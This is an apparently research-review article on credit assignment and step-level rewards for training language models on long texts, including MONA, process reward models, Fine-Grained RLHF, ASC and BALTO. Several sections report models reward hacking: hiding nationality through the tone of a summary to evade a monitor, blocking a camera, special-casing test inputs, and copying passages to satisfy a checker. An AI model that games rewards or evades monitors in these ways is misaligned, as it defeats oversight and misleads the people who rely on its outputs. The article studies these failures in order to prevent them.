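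The loan task is closer to long-form writing. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Each decision earned +1 or −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA-trained model averaged roughly that.

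The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, writing more gloomily about an English applicant than about a Welsh one with the same finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities in the applications, its score fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's score stayed about the same. The step score for the summary did not prevent this cheating. In long texts, a judge that checks each section for a list of faults may likewise miss what one section passes to the next.

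The third setting is a grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the MONA team's released results and found that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Its approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly, and no one training report-writing models has such a policy.

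### Hacks that MONA leaves in place

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, and the team needed a penalty on long code to discourage this. A paragraph that flatters the council or invents a statistic also cheats within one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect than those spread over many steps, and advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately.

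By the MONA team's definition, a report with a single outcome reward is one long step, so there is no credit between steps for MONA to remove. *MONA three month later*, an update from the same team, compares this to ordinary training on human ratings, which typically treats each chatbot response as one step. Multi-step hacking becomes possible in a report once trainers score its passages separately and credit early passages with the scores of later ones.

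The overseer's foresight can also be wrong. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in 2020 with the example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. A reader judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the reader foresees that the book will sell but does not realise that it will be propaganda, the AI is rewarded for the first step towards propaganda. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, who co-led the MONA work, about this example. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the preparations for a hack usually look odd to the overseer and score lower than an honest plan.

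That answer depends on the overseer not knowing too much about how the text will turn out. In one version of the loan task, the team replaced the approval with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the summary received the reward for that decision. Hacking returned, because the summary-writer learned to sway the frozen model through the summary's tone.

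The same objection applies to finishing a partly written report several times and scoring the completed versions. That method gives each paragraph accurate credit and would correctly score opening B higher. It would also reward an introduction that promises almost nothing, since the completed reports would score well.

### What short-sighted training costs

A policy trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy whose value the overseer cannot see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Similarly, a policy could fail to learn to write an essay with an unusual structure if the judge recognises its merit only at the end. In early 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still notice and patch.

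The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, observed that human experts took move 37 seriously once they saw it, and that looking about ten moves ahead often reveals the point of a strange opening move. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, and a writing judge only has to recognise a promising opening. However, careful approval is expensive, and Lindner thought it probably costs more than MONA saves in computing.

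One compromise is to credit each paragraph with the scores of the next one or two paragraphs as well as its own. This tends to improve performance and create more room for reward hacking, but neither effect is certain. The MONA paper gives a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better over two steps leads to a bad outcome later.

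Follow-up work has not settled how well MONA performs with an imperfect overseer. In the grid setting, Heath replaced the ideal approval with small classifiers that predicted whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

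### Coherence and outline scores as a substitute for foresight

A judge's rubric score can serve as approval under MONA's rules if the judge does not see what the policy writes next. In both language-model settings, the approval was close to a single rubric item, which was whether the tests were correct in one and whether the summary referred to nationality in the other. But in the loan task that item had little effect. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign, so that references to nationality earned a reward, and the results hardly changed. Cutting off later rewards had prevented the hacking, so the experiment is not evidence that a rubric item can supply foresight.

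Some methods for long texts, such as SH-PRM, include a score for coherence. If the judge checks whether a paragraph follows from the text before it, the score can catch a contradiction or a repeated point. It cannot help choose an opening, because an opening has no text before it. Openings A and B would get the same coherence score, and A would still score higher overall, 4 to 3. The gardener's watch might even lose marks for having no connection to the rest of the chapter.

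An outline written in advance is more promising because it describes what the later sections will need. If the outline specifies that section 2 defines colour temperature for use in section 6, a judge can reward the definition when it appears. The same is true of a clue if the outline lists it. How closely a passage follows the outline is therefore a fair estimate of its later usefulness, but the estimate is only as good as the outline, and the policy gets no reward for a better idea it produces halfway through.

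If the policy also writes the outline, training can corrupt that step too. Rewarding the outline with the scores that later passages earn for following it would favour outlines that are easy to follow, just as the programming model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. A judge should approve the outline separately, based on whether a report built on it would serve the council, and the later scores should not count towards the outline's reward.

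With a more direct rubric item, the judge would predict how much a passage will help later sections. Farquhar and colleagues expect that approval should often take this form, with the overseer predicting a step's usefulness without seeing the agent's later actions. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, whereas a judge of a long report might have to look ahead over thirty sections. Trainers could measure the judge's accuracy by having the policy finish each of a sample of reports several times and comparing the scores of the finished reports with the judge's predictions. They would have to keep those scores out of the reward, or the policy could again be rewarded for setting up a hack.

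## Dividing a text into steps and scoring them without a right answer

SH-PRM and MONA both assume that a text can be divided into steps and that something can score each one. Even in mathematics, the division is uncertain. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a model's reasoning does not divide naturally into steps, and that a wrong step can help by ruling out a dead end.

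### One passage at five sizes

Suppose the street-light report contains this paragraph:

> The council spends £84,000 a year on electricity for its street lights. LEDs use half as much power, so they would save £42,000 a year. The new lights would cost £252,000 and pay for themselves in six years.

| Step | Example | What a scorer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | "so they would save £42,000 a year" | Grammar, and the arithmetic if the scorer also has the earlier text |
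| Sentence | The whole second sentence | Clarity, and whether the conclusion follows from the reason |
| Claim | LEDs use half as much power as the present lights | Whether it is true |
| Paragraph | All three sentences | Whether the case for the saving is complete |
| Section | This paragraph plus those on maintenance and borrowing | Whether the costs are balanced and agree with each other |

Claims are the easiest to check, because a scorer can compare each one with a source. But they don't always correspond to separate stretches of text. If LEDs actually save only a third of the power, the yearly saving is £28,000 and the payback period is nine years, so a single mistake by the writer makes three claims in the passage false. Checking claims also misses omissions. Every figure could be right while the paragraph leaves out the interest on a loan, which only a scorer that reads the paragraph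 or section can detect.

Small steps allow precise credit, but mostly for trivial qualities. A large step gives the scorer enough text to judge properly, but its good and bad sentences all receive the same score. Smaller steps also mean more steps to score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses single tokens as steps for very short answers, phrases for medium ones and sentences for longer ones, mainly to keep the number of steps manageable. For a report, the paragraph seems to be the smallest step at which a scorer can assess an argument, perhaps with a separate check on claims.

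### Human labels

The most direct way to score steps is to ask people, who could mark each paragraph of a report good, neutral or bad, much as they marked lines of mathematics for Lightman and colleagues. This does not require a final answer that can be checked, so in principle it works for essays.

Labeling every paragraph takes a lot of reading. Ten thousand reports of twenty paragraphs each would need 200,000 labels, and judging the twentieth paragraph fairly requires knowing the other nineteen. The labels also go out of date as training changes what the model writes. Cui and colleagues consider it infeasible to keep collecting detailed step labels during training.

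For this reason, few projects have relied on people. *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven earlier PRM projects, all on mathematics. Two used human labels, one used a language model's judgements, and the other eight used known final answers.

### Counting correct endings

The usual way to exploit a known answer is to estimate how often a step leads to it. From the end of the step, the policy writes N continuations, and a program gives each a mark c of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, set out two ways to turn the marks into a label for the step:

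hard label = max(c₁, …, c_N)

soft label = (c₁ + … + c_N) / N

If two of eight continuations from a step reach the right answer, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.25. The hard label overrates a bad step when one continuation reaches the right answer by luck, while the soft label underrates a sound step when the policy is too weak to finish the problem. Both labels take a lot of computation, since eight continuations from each of ten steps make 80 solutions per problem. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

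A recent variant for biomedical questions, *MedCoast* (2026), also considers how close a step is to an answer:

score = α × share of correct endings + (1 − α) × (depth of the step / depth of the nearest correct ending)

If the quickest correct continuation from step 3 ends at step 6, the second fraction is 0.5. If no continuation reaches a correct ending, both fractions are zero. The method as it stands therefore fails for essays, which have no correct endings.

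Averaging still makes sense if a reward model's score for the finished text replaces the check, as when the policy completes a partly written report several times. OpenPRM gets such averages without writing continuations. It samples many answers to a prompt, splits them into sentences and builds a tree in which near-identical sentences become one node. The value of a node is

V = sum of the scores of the answers that pass through it / number of those answers

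Sullivan and Koller showed that GRPO already gives this average implicitly to a shared beginning, but OpenPRM tolerates small differences in wording. It also trains a separate scorer on pairs of better and worse steps, so what it learns can carry over to new texts. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 3 to 5 per cent on RewardBench, which tests how well a scorer picks the better answer, not how well it trains a policy. Long reports also share few sentences, and a sentence that occurs in only one report gets that report's score, which doesn't show how much the sentence contributed.

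### Scores implied by a model of outcomes

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores from labels for whole answers, and Cui and colleagues built a training method called PRIME on it. The scorer is a language model that starts as a copy of a reference model. Its score for a text y is

score(y) = β × log [ P_scorer(y) / P_reference(y) ]

Training adjusts the scorer until right answers score high and wrong ones low. The logarithm splits this score into one part per token:

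token reward = β × log [ P_scorer(token | earlier text) / P_reference(token | earlier text) ]

With β at 0.05, the value in both papers, a token's reward is about +0.035 if the scorer gives it a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2. If the scorer gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is about −0.035. Because each token gets its own reward, nobody has to decide where a step begins.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards after token t is

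β × log ( average of e^(score/β) over the reference model's continuations )

The running total lies between the average score of the possible endings and the highest one, which correspond to the soft and hard labels. Suppose two endings are equally likely and score 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, while the running total is 0.62 if β is 1 and 0.97 if β is 0.05. The method therefore gives a result similar to sampling continuations without sampling any. However, the identity holds for any pair of language models, even if the scorer is badly trained. It guarantees only that the token rewards agree with the scorer's score for the whole text, which may itself be wrong.

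In PRIME, the policy writes four answers to each problem and a program marks them, using known answers for mathematics and test cases for code. PRIME uses the marks to update the scorer, which then supplies token rewards. It computes one advantage from the token rewards and another from the outcome reward, then adds the two. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, PRIME took 40 per cent as many steps as outcome-only training to reach the same training reward. After 240 steps it averaged 41.0 per cent on seven tests of mathematics and programming, against 36.9 per cent with outcome rewards alone.

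Updating the scorer was essential. When Cui and colleagues kept a scorer fixed, it began with high accuracy but became steadily worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as the policy changed, while the updated scorers improved. This is good evidence that step rewards can help a policy learn, which Uesato and colleagues did not find in their earlier experiments.

This method carries over to essays only in part. The formula needs no answer key, because Yuan and colleagues also trained scorers on pairs of better and worse answers, and a judge could supply such pairs for reports. But the pairs they used were right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. PRIME's updates also work because the marks come from an exact check. If the marks came from a judge that favors flattery, each update would make the scorer better at finding and rewarding flattering words.

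### Sharing out the score of a whole text

Another approach takes the score for a finished text from an ordinary reward model and divides it among the tokens. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention, the set of weights by which it combines information from different tokens. They take the weights in the last layer at the point where the model produces its score, average them and rescale them to add up to 1 over the generated text. Then

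reward for token t = attention weight of token t × score of the whole text

This method takes almost no extra computation and doesn't need an ending that can be checked. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole score. If the reward model gives report A 8 points while attending mostly to the muddled recommendation, the recommendation receives most of those points. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

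They compared three ways of delivering the same total reward and reported the average reward during training.

| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In the dialogue task, spreading the reward evenly produced most of the gain, even though an even spread doesn't indicate which words were good. The benefit there seems to come from steadier training. Chan and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that also trains a predictor of future reward, and found that the predictor learned more easily from frequent rewards. GRPO has no such predictor, so it may gain less.

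The team also varied the length of the film reviews. End-of-text rewards became unstable as the reviews grew longer, while both kinds of spread reward stayed stable. This trend is encouraging, but the longest reviews were 140 to 160 tokens, about a paragraph, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with a text of 14,000 tokens.

Chan and colleagues prove that a policy that is best under the spread rewards is also best under the original score, because the shares add up to the whole score. Training can still go wrong before it reaches that policy. Leaving earlier rewards out of a paragraph's update is safe only if the paragraph cannot change them. Here it can, because the reward model computes its attention after the text is complete. Suppose a report scores 8 with either of two closing paragraphs, but one receives 20 per cent of the attention and the other 40 per cent. Their rewards are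 then 1.6 and 3.2, so training favours the second, although it makes the report no better.

Cao and colleagues object that attention was never meant to measure credit. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The members here are pieces of text, and v(S) is the reward model's score for a text that keeps only the pieces in the set S and leaves the others blank. The credit for piece i among N pieces is

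credit(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

This is the average amount the piece adds to the score across all the orders in which the pieces could be added. Suppose a cost analysis scores 3 alone, a recommendation scores 1 alone, and the two together score 8. The analysis adds 3 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its credit is 5. The recommendation adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its credit is 3. A piece that lowers the score on average gets negative credit, which is impossible when credit comes from attention.

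Twenty paragraphs have more than a million subsets, so Cao and colleagues group the pieces and approximate. The reward model also has to score texts with pieces missing, which are unlike the texts people normally compare. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and instructions, models trained with their method learned faster and reached higher rewards than those trained with the attention-based method. However, neither method adds information about quality, so if the reward model fails to detect a contradiction between two sections, dividing up its score will not penalise the contradiction.

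### A judge with a rubric

A judge can score a paragraph directly. It receives the prompt, the text so far, the new paragraph and a rubric with weights, and a program combines the marks:

step score = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weights

Suppose a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 5, completeness 3 and clarity 2, and the judge gives the payback paragraph marks of 8, 4 and 9. The mark for completeness is low because the paragraph leaves out interest. The step score is the weighted average, (40 + 12 + 18) / 10 = 7.

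Steps can be scored without a checkable final answer if the rubric does not depend on one. According to *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (2025), hand-written criteria for step rewards often do, because they measure how relevant a step is to a reference answer. Accuracy is also hard to score, since a judge that sees only the report cannot know the council's electricity bill. *OpenReward* (2025) proposes giving reward models tools to look up outside sources while they evaluate long texts.

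Of these sources, a judge with a rubric is the most practical for essays. It is cheaper than human labels and can find a fault in one paragraph without first scoring the whole report. The quality of the scores then depends on how good the judge is.

### How accurately scorers judge long texts

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 reward models and judges on complete responses. It has five subtasks: answering questions, writing from retrieved documents, chat, creative and professional writing, and mathematical reasoning. The preferred responses average about 2,800 tokens in the writing subtask and 6,200 in reasoning.

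More than 15 language models wrote the responses. For the four subtasks without exact answers, GPT-4o produced weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses on them. Huang and colleagues then matched a response with three lower-scoring ones, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked the higher-scoring response above all three. For mathematics, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones.

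A scorer passes an item only if it ranks the preferred response above all three others, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, or half the time in mathematics. The best overall accuracy was 74.9 per cent, from a reward model with only 3 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 reached 74.6 per cent, and the median of the 22 top scorers that the paper lists was about 70 per cent. The best accuracy on writing alone was 83.1 per cent.

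These figures measure agreement with labels from two language models, not from human readers. GPT-4o's judgments matched the final labels only 60.9 per cent of the time, although its scores had helped to define them. The comparisons may also be easier than those in training, because many of the rejected responses came from smaller models, whereas GRPO compares texts from a single policy, and these tend to be closer in quality.

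Judges did much worse when they scored responses one at a time than when they chose the best of the four. These are the accuracies on the writing subtask:

| Judge | Scoring each response | Choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.9% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.0% | 72.2% |

Huang and colleagues explain that judges often give the same score to responses of similar quality, and the test counts a tie as a failure. A tie does less harm in training than a wrong ranking, but GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all have the same score. Ties matter for step rewards because a judge normally scores paragraphs one at a time. Paragraphs from different reports are hard to compare directly, since each depends on the text before it. The judges tested date from 2024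 and early 2025, so newer ones may separate the responses better.

Huang and colleagues also tested how the length of a response and the position of a single error affect whether models detect the error. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two versions of each, one with a false or harmful statement and the other with a correct or harmless one in the same place. GPT-4o found errors fairly reliably in responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter reward model handled long responses better but was most accurate when the error came near the end.

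This gives some support to step scoring, because a scorer that receives a report one paragraph at a time always finds the new paragraph at the end of its input, where both models did comparatively well. But it still has to search the middle of the earlier text to notice that the new paragraph contradicts something on page 3. The inserted errors were also isolated statements, so the test does not measure whether a scorer can recognise a weak argument or a badly placed section.

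### A team that found no step reward that worked

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report that they tried a wide range of step rewards and found none effective. They trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two kinds of puzzle: working out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, and deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. About half of the puzzles lack the information needed for an answer, and the model should recognise this.

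The team divided the reasoning at sentence ends, at line breaks or at tags the model wrote. They either applied the outcome reward only to the answer and step rewards to the reasoning, or applied a mix of both rewards to the reasoning. The step scores came from a judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these attempts gave any of the models a useful learning signal on either kind of puzzle.

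Liu and colleagues give no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any of them came to working. The puzzles were also very hard for such small models. After ordinary GRPO on the price puzzles, all three models answered "Unknown" every time. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of samples helped. A policy that already writes passable reports provides more useful samples for training.

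But in the price puzzles, a rule could check the value at each step exactly, which no rule can do for a report. If step rewards failed even there, an accurate scorer may not be enough to make them work. The team also complained that a plausible reward for one kind of puzzle did not suit the other. Writing varies far more than two kinds of logic puzzle do. For example, a rubric that rewards stating the conclusion early would suit a council report but not a detective story.

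## Sentence-level rewards in long-form question answering

Liu and colleagues found no benefit from step rewards on logic puzzles, but results on explanatory prose have been better. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test and introduced a method called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The main task was to answer an ambiguous question using a few Wikipedia passages. For example, "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" requires two names and an explanation, because the office changed hands that July.

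### Three scorers and one reward

Annotators read one model-written answer to each of 2,853 training questions and highlighted its faults. Wu and colleagues trained three scorers on these marks.

| Fault | Unit that gets a score | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence, ending at a comma, semicolon or full stop | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
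| Missing information | Whole answer | A number learned from pairs of answers | 0.3 |

The reward for token t combines all three:

reward(t) = Σ over scorers k of [ w_k × R_k(unit ending at t) ] − β × log [ P_policy(token) / P_start(token) ]

Here w_k is the weight of scorer k, and R_k is zero unless one of that scorer's units ends at token t. The last term is the KL penalty, applied at each token.

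The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The model's first sentence, that boiling takes longer there, is relevant but false, so it receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is correct and receives 0.3 + 0.5, plus 0.3 for completeness because it ends the answer, for a total of 1.1.

The training algorithm was PPO, which also credits a sentence with later rewards, so the policy could learn to write an opening that increases them.

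### Toxicity, scored sentence by sentence

Wu and colleagues first tried the idea on a simpler task, training GPT-2 to continue web text without producing toxic language. Their only scorer was Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. The reward for a sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. If one sentence raises toxicity from 0.1 to 0.4 and the next lowers it to 0.3, their rewards are −0.3 and +0.1.

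As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward depends only on how toxic the finished text is. The whole-text reward, 1 minus the final toxicity, ranks finished texts in the same order, so the two methods differ mainly in when the reward arrives.

The team sampled four continuations of each test prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score among the four. It was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The sentence-trained model also wrote more fluently, with a perplexity of 9.77 against 11.75. (Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and the original model scored 9.58.)

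This is good evidence for step rewards on very short texts. The 48-token limit leaves room for two or three sentences. Both the training rewards and the test scores came from Perspective, so the policy may have learned to exploit the detector's mistakes. The team also tuned the two methods separately, which left the whole-text version with a KL penalty three times as large.

### What readers preferred

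The policy for question answering was T5-large, a small model even in 2023, which the team first fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers. The baseline was ordinary preference training, with a reward model trained on the same annotators' comparisons of whole answers. These comparisons took about six minutes per question, as did the annotations for the sentence-level rewards.

Annotators then compared the two policies' answers to 200 test questions. They preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answer for 61 questions and the other policy's answer for 49, and judged the remaining 90 a tie. If people had no real preference, a gap at least that wide would occur more than a quarter of the time. Fine-Grained RLHF's advantage in completeness is better supported, with 39 wins, 19 losses and 142 ties.

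The gain in factual accuracy was clearer than the overall preference. The fact scorer rated 74.9 per cent of sentences free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1 per cent after preference training and 81.6 per cent after Fine-Grained RLHF. Human annotators also found the fewest factual errors in answers from Fine-Grained RLHF. Relevance hardly improved. About 51 per cent of sub-sentences passed the relevance scorer both before and after Fine-Grained RLHF, while preference training lowered the figure to 48 per cent.

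### Relevance against completeness

Relevance stayed flat because the scorers' rewards conflict. A background fact from the passages makes an answer more complete, but the relevance scorer may count it as a digression. In training, the relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose, until the two reached a balance.

Wu and colleagues retrained the policy with each scorer removed in turn and measured the results on their development questions.

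| Scorers in training | Sub-sentences that pass for relevance | Sentences that pass for facts | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance scorer | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No fact scorer | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness scorer | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance scorer, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages. Without the fact scorer, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

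The weights explain much of this. A true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for each of its sub-sentences, so its net reward is +0.2 with one sub-sentence and -0.1 with two. If the relevance weight is zero, every true sentence earns 0.5, relevant or not, so the policy keeps adding them.

Small changes in the relevance weight change the style of the answers. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average length on the test questions was 75, 99 and 110. Factual accuracy rose with length, since the longer answers took more of their content from the passages. The team presents adjusting the weight as a way to suit different readers. But someone has to decide how to weigh digressions against omissions, and a long report has many more than three qualities to balance.

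### How reliable the scorers were

The relevance scorer matched human labels on 69.6 per cent of sub-sentences, and the fact scorer matched them on 77.8 per cent of sentences. The completeness scorer picked the more complete of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time. The preference model, which scored whole answers, matched people's choices only 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

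Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a specific fault is easier to judge than overall quality. That is plausible, but the figures are not directly comparable. The team built the completeness pairs automatically, by measuring how much of the required information each answer covered, and such labels may be easier to predict than people's preferences. The fact scorer's 77.8 per cent is also less impressive given that about 68 per cent of the sentences in its training data had no error, so a scorer that approved every sentence would do almost as well.

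Agreement between two human annotators was higher. They agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83 per cent of cases, whether a sentence had a factual error in 92 per cent, and whether an answer was complete in 85 per cent. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the team scored fixed units instead of the highlighted words. For a report, this suggests asking whether a paragraph has a given fault rather than which words cause it.

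The team found that many of the fact scorer's mistakes were on sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it. Training a policy on such a scorer could therefore encourage copying.

### Holding the feedback fixed

Fine-Grained RLHF gives rewards more often than its question-answering baseline does, and it learns from labelled faults instead of overall preferences. Either difference could explain the better answers. A fair test of reward frequency would add up the same three reward models' scores and give the total at the end of the answer, but Wu and colleagues do not report one. The answers are also short, since the human-written references average about 65 words.

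Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) come much closer to such a test in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions from supplied passages. A checker estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence. One version gives the whole answer a single reward, the share of its sentences that pass. Another gives each sentence its own reward and compares it with the rewards of all other sentences in the eight answers GRPO sampled for the question. Both versions use the same checker, threshold and KL penalty.

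These results are for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five sets of questions. The error rate covers only sentences the model put in its own words, and a judge from a different model family measured it. ASC is the team's own method.

| Training | Error rate | Supported sentences in own words, per answer | Share of text copied | Words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 5% |
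| One reward per answer | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23% |
| One reward per sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

Sentence rewards lowered the error rate more than the whole-answer reward did, with half as many refusals. But they did not increase the number of supported sentences in the model's own words, and the model copied more than it did before training. The two Llama models also made fewer errors with sentence rewards than with whole-answer rewards, and also copied more than before training. On Qwen3.5-4B, the whole-answer policy had a lower error rate than the sentence-reward policy, 3.1 per cent against 4.5, but it declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions.

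Copying raises the reward because a copied sentence is almost certain to pass the checker. On one of the question sets, the checker rejected Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied. When the team trained this model on the whole-answer reward with no KL penalty, the copied share of its text rose from 39 to 73 per cent and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87 to 99 out of 100, but the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5 to 27.6 per cent.

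### Paying only for what the model wrote

ASC, short for Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence no credit unless it passes three tests:

- Less than half of it consists of runs of five or more words copied from the passages.
- The checker does not accept it on the strength of the question alone, which excludes empty sentences such as "The song was released."
- The passages support it, with a probability p above 0.5.

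A sentence that passes all three checks receives a credit of 1 − ln p / ln 0.5. The credit is 0.26 at p = 0.6 and 0.85 at p = 0.9, so the policy gets more credit for sentences that the checker scores with high confidence. ASC then applies GRPO's advantage formula to sentences instead of answers, so a copied sentence always ranks last, even in an excellent answer.

Ordinary GRPO hardly distinguishes copied sentences from supported ones in the model's own words. Pham and colleagues tested this with the whole-answer reward on samples from the untrained models. Excluding sentences whose probability would not change, GRPO would reinforce 72.0 per cent of the copied sentences and 75.5 per cent of the supported ones in the model's own words. This is direct evidence for the first premise, that one score is a weak signal, even in answers of about a hundred words.

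The team also ran ASC with the same three tests but a single advantage for the whole answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, this version had an average error rate of about 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the sentence version. It wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own, 3.3 per answer against 3.0. So with the tests unchanged, assigning credit by sentence made this model more accurate but slightly less productive. The comparison covers one model, and the whole-answer version was trained only once.

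Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38 per cent and raised the number of supported sentences in the model's own words by a median of 46 per cent, so the gain in accuracy did not come from saying less. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences, 24.8 per cent after training compared with 33.2 per cent before. Two judges rated the answers about equal overall to the untrained model's. One drawback is that ASC rewards answering but never declining, so the trained models refuse less often even when the passages do not contain the answer.

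ASC trains each sentence purely on its own credit, which probably does little harm in a five-sentence answer made of separate facts.

### Penalising only the wrong words

A finer method still comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*. A language model extracts each factual claim from an answer, compares it with a reference document and marks the smallest piece of text that makes a claim wrong. If a report says that the new lights pay for themselves in six years and the source says nine, only "six" is at fault. The advantages are then

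- −1 for each wrong token
- N⁻ / N⁺ for each token in a supported claim
- 0 for everything else

where N⁻ and N⁺ are the numbers of wrong and supported tokens. With 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, and the advantages add up to zero. In an answer with no errors they are all zero, so the policy gains nothing by padding a correct answer with safe facts.

Li and colleagues compared this with GRPO that rewarded the whole answer for its share of correct claims, using the same language model as the verifier. Below, an answer is "accurate" if it has no unsupported claims, and "as full" if it has at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. RAGTruth covers several kinds of task with source documents, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions.

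| Model and test | Accurate, untrained | Accurate, whole-answer reward | Accurate, BALTO | As full, whole-answer reward | As full, BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 40.4% | 92.0% | 98.4% | 73.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 62.2% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 50.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1% | 78.2% | 88.7% | 43.6% | 42.1% |

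Training on claim checks produced most of the improvement, and BALTO's finer-grained credit added between 1 and 11 points. Both methods seem to have gained some of their accuracy by making fewer claims. In the last row, 58 per cent of BALTO's answers contain fewer claims than the untrained model's. This measure is crude, though, because it treats an answer with one fewer claim the same as an answer with half as many, and two answers from an unchanged model would often differ by a claim or two.

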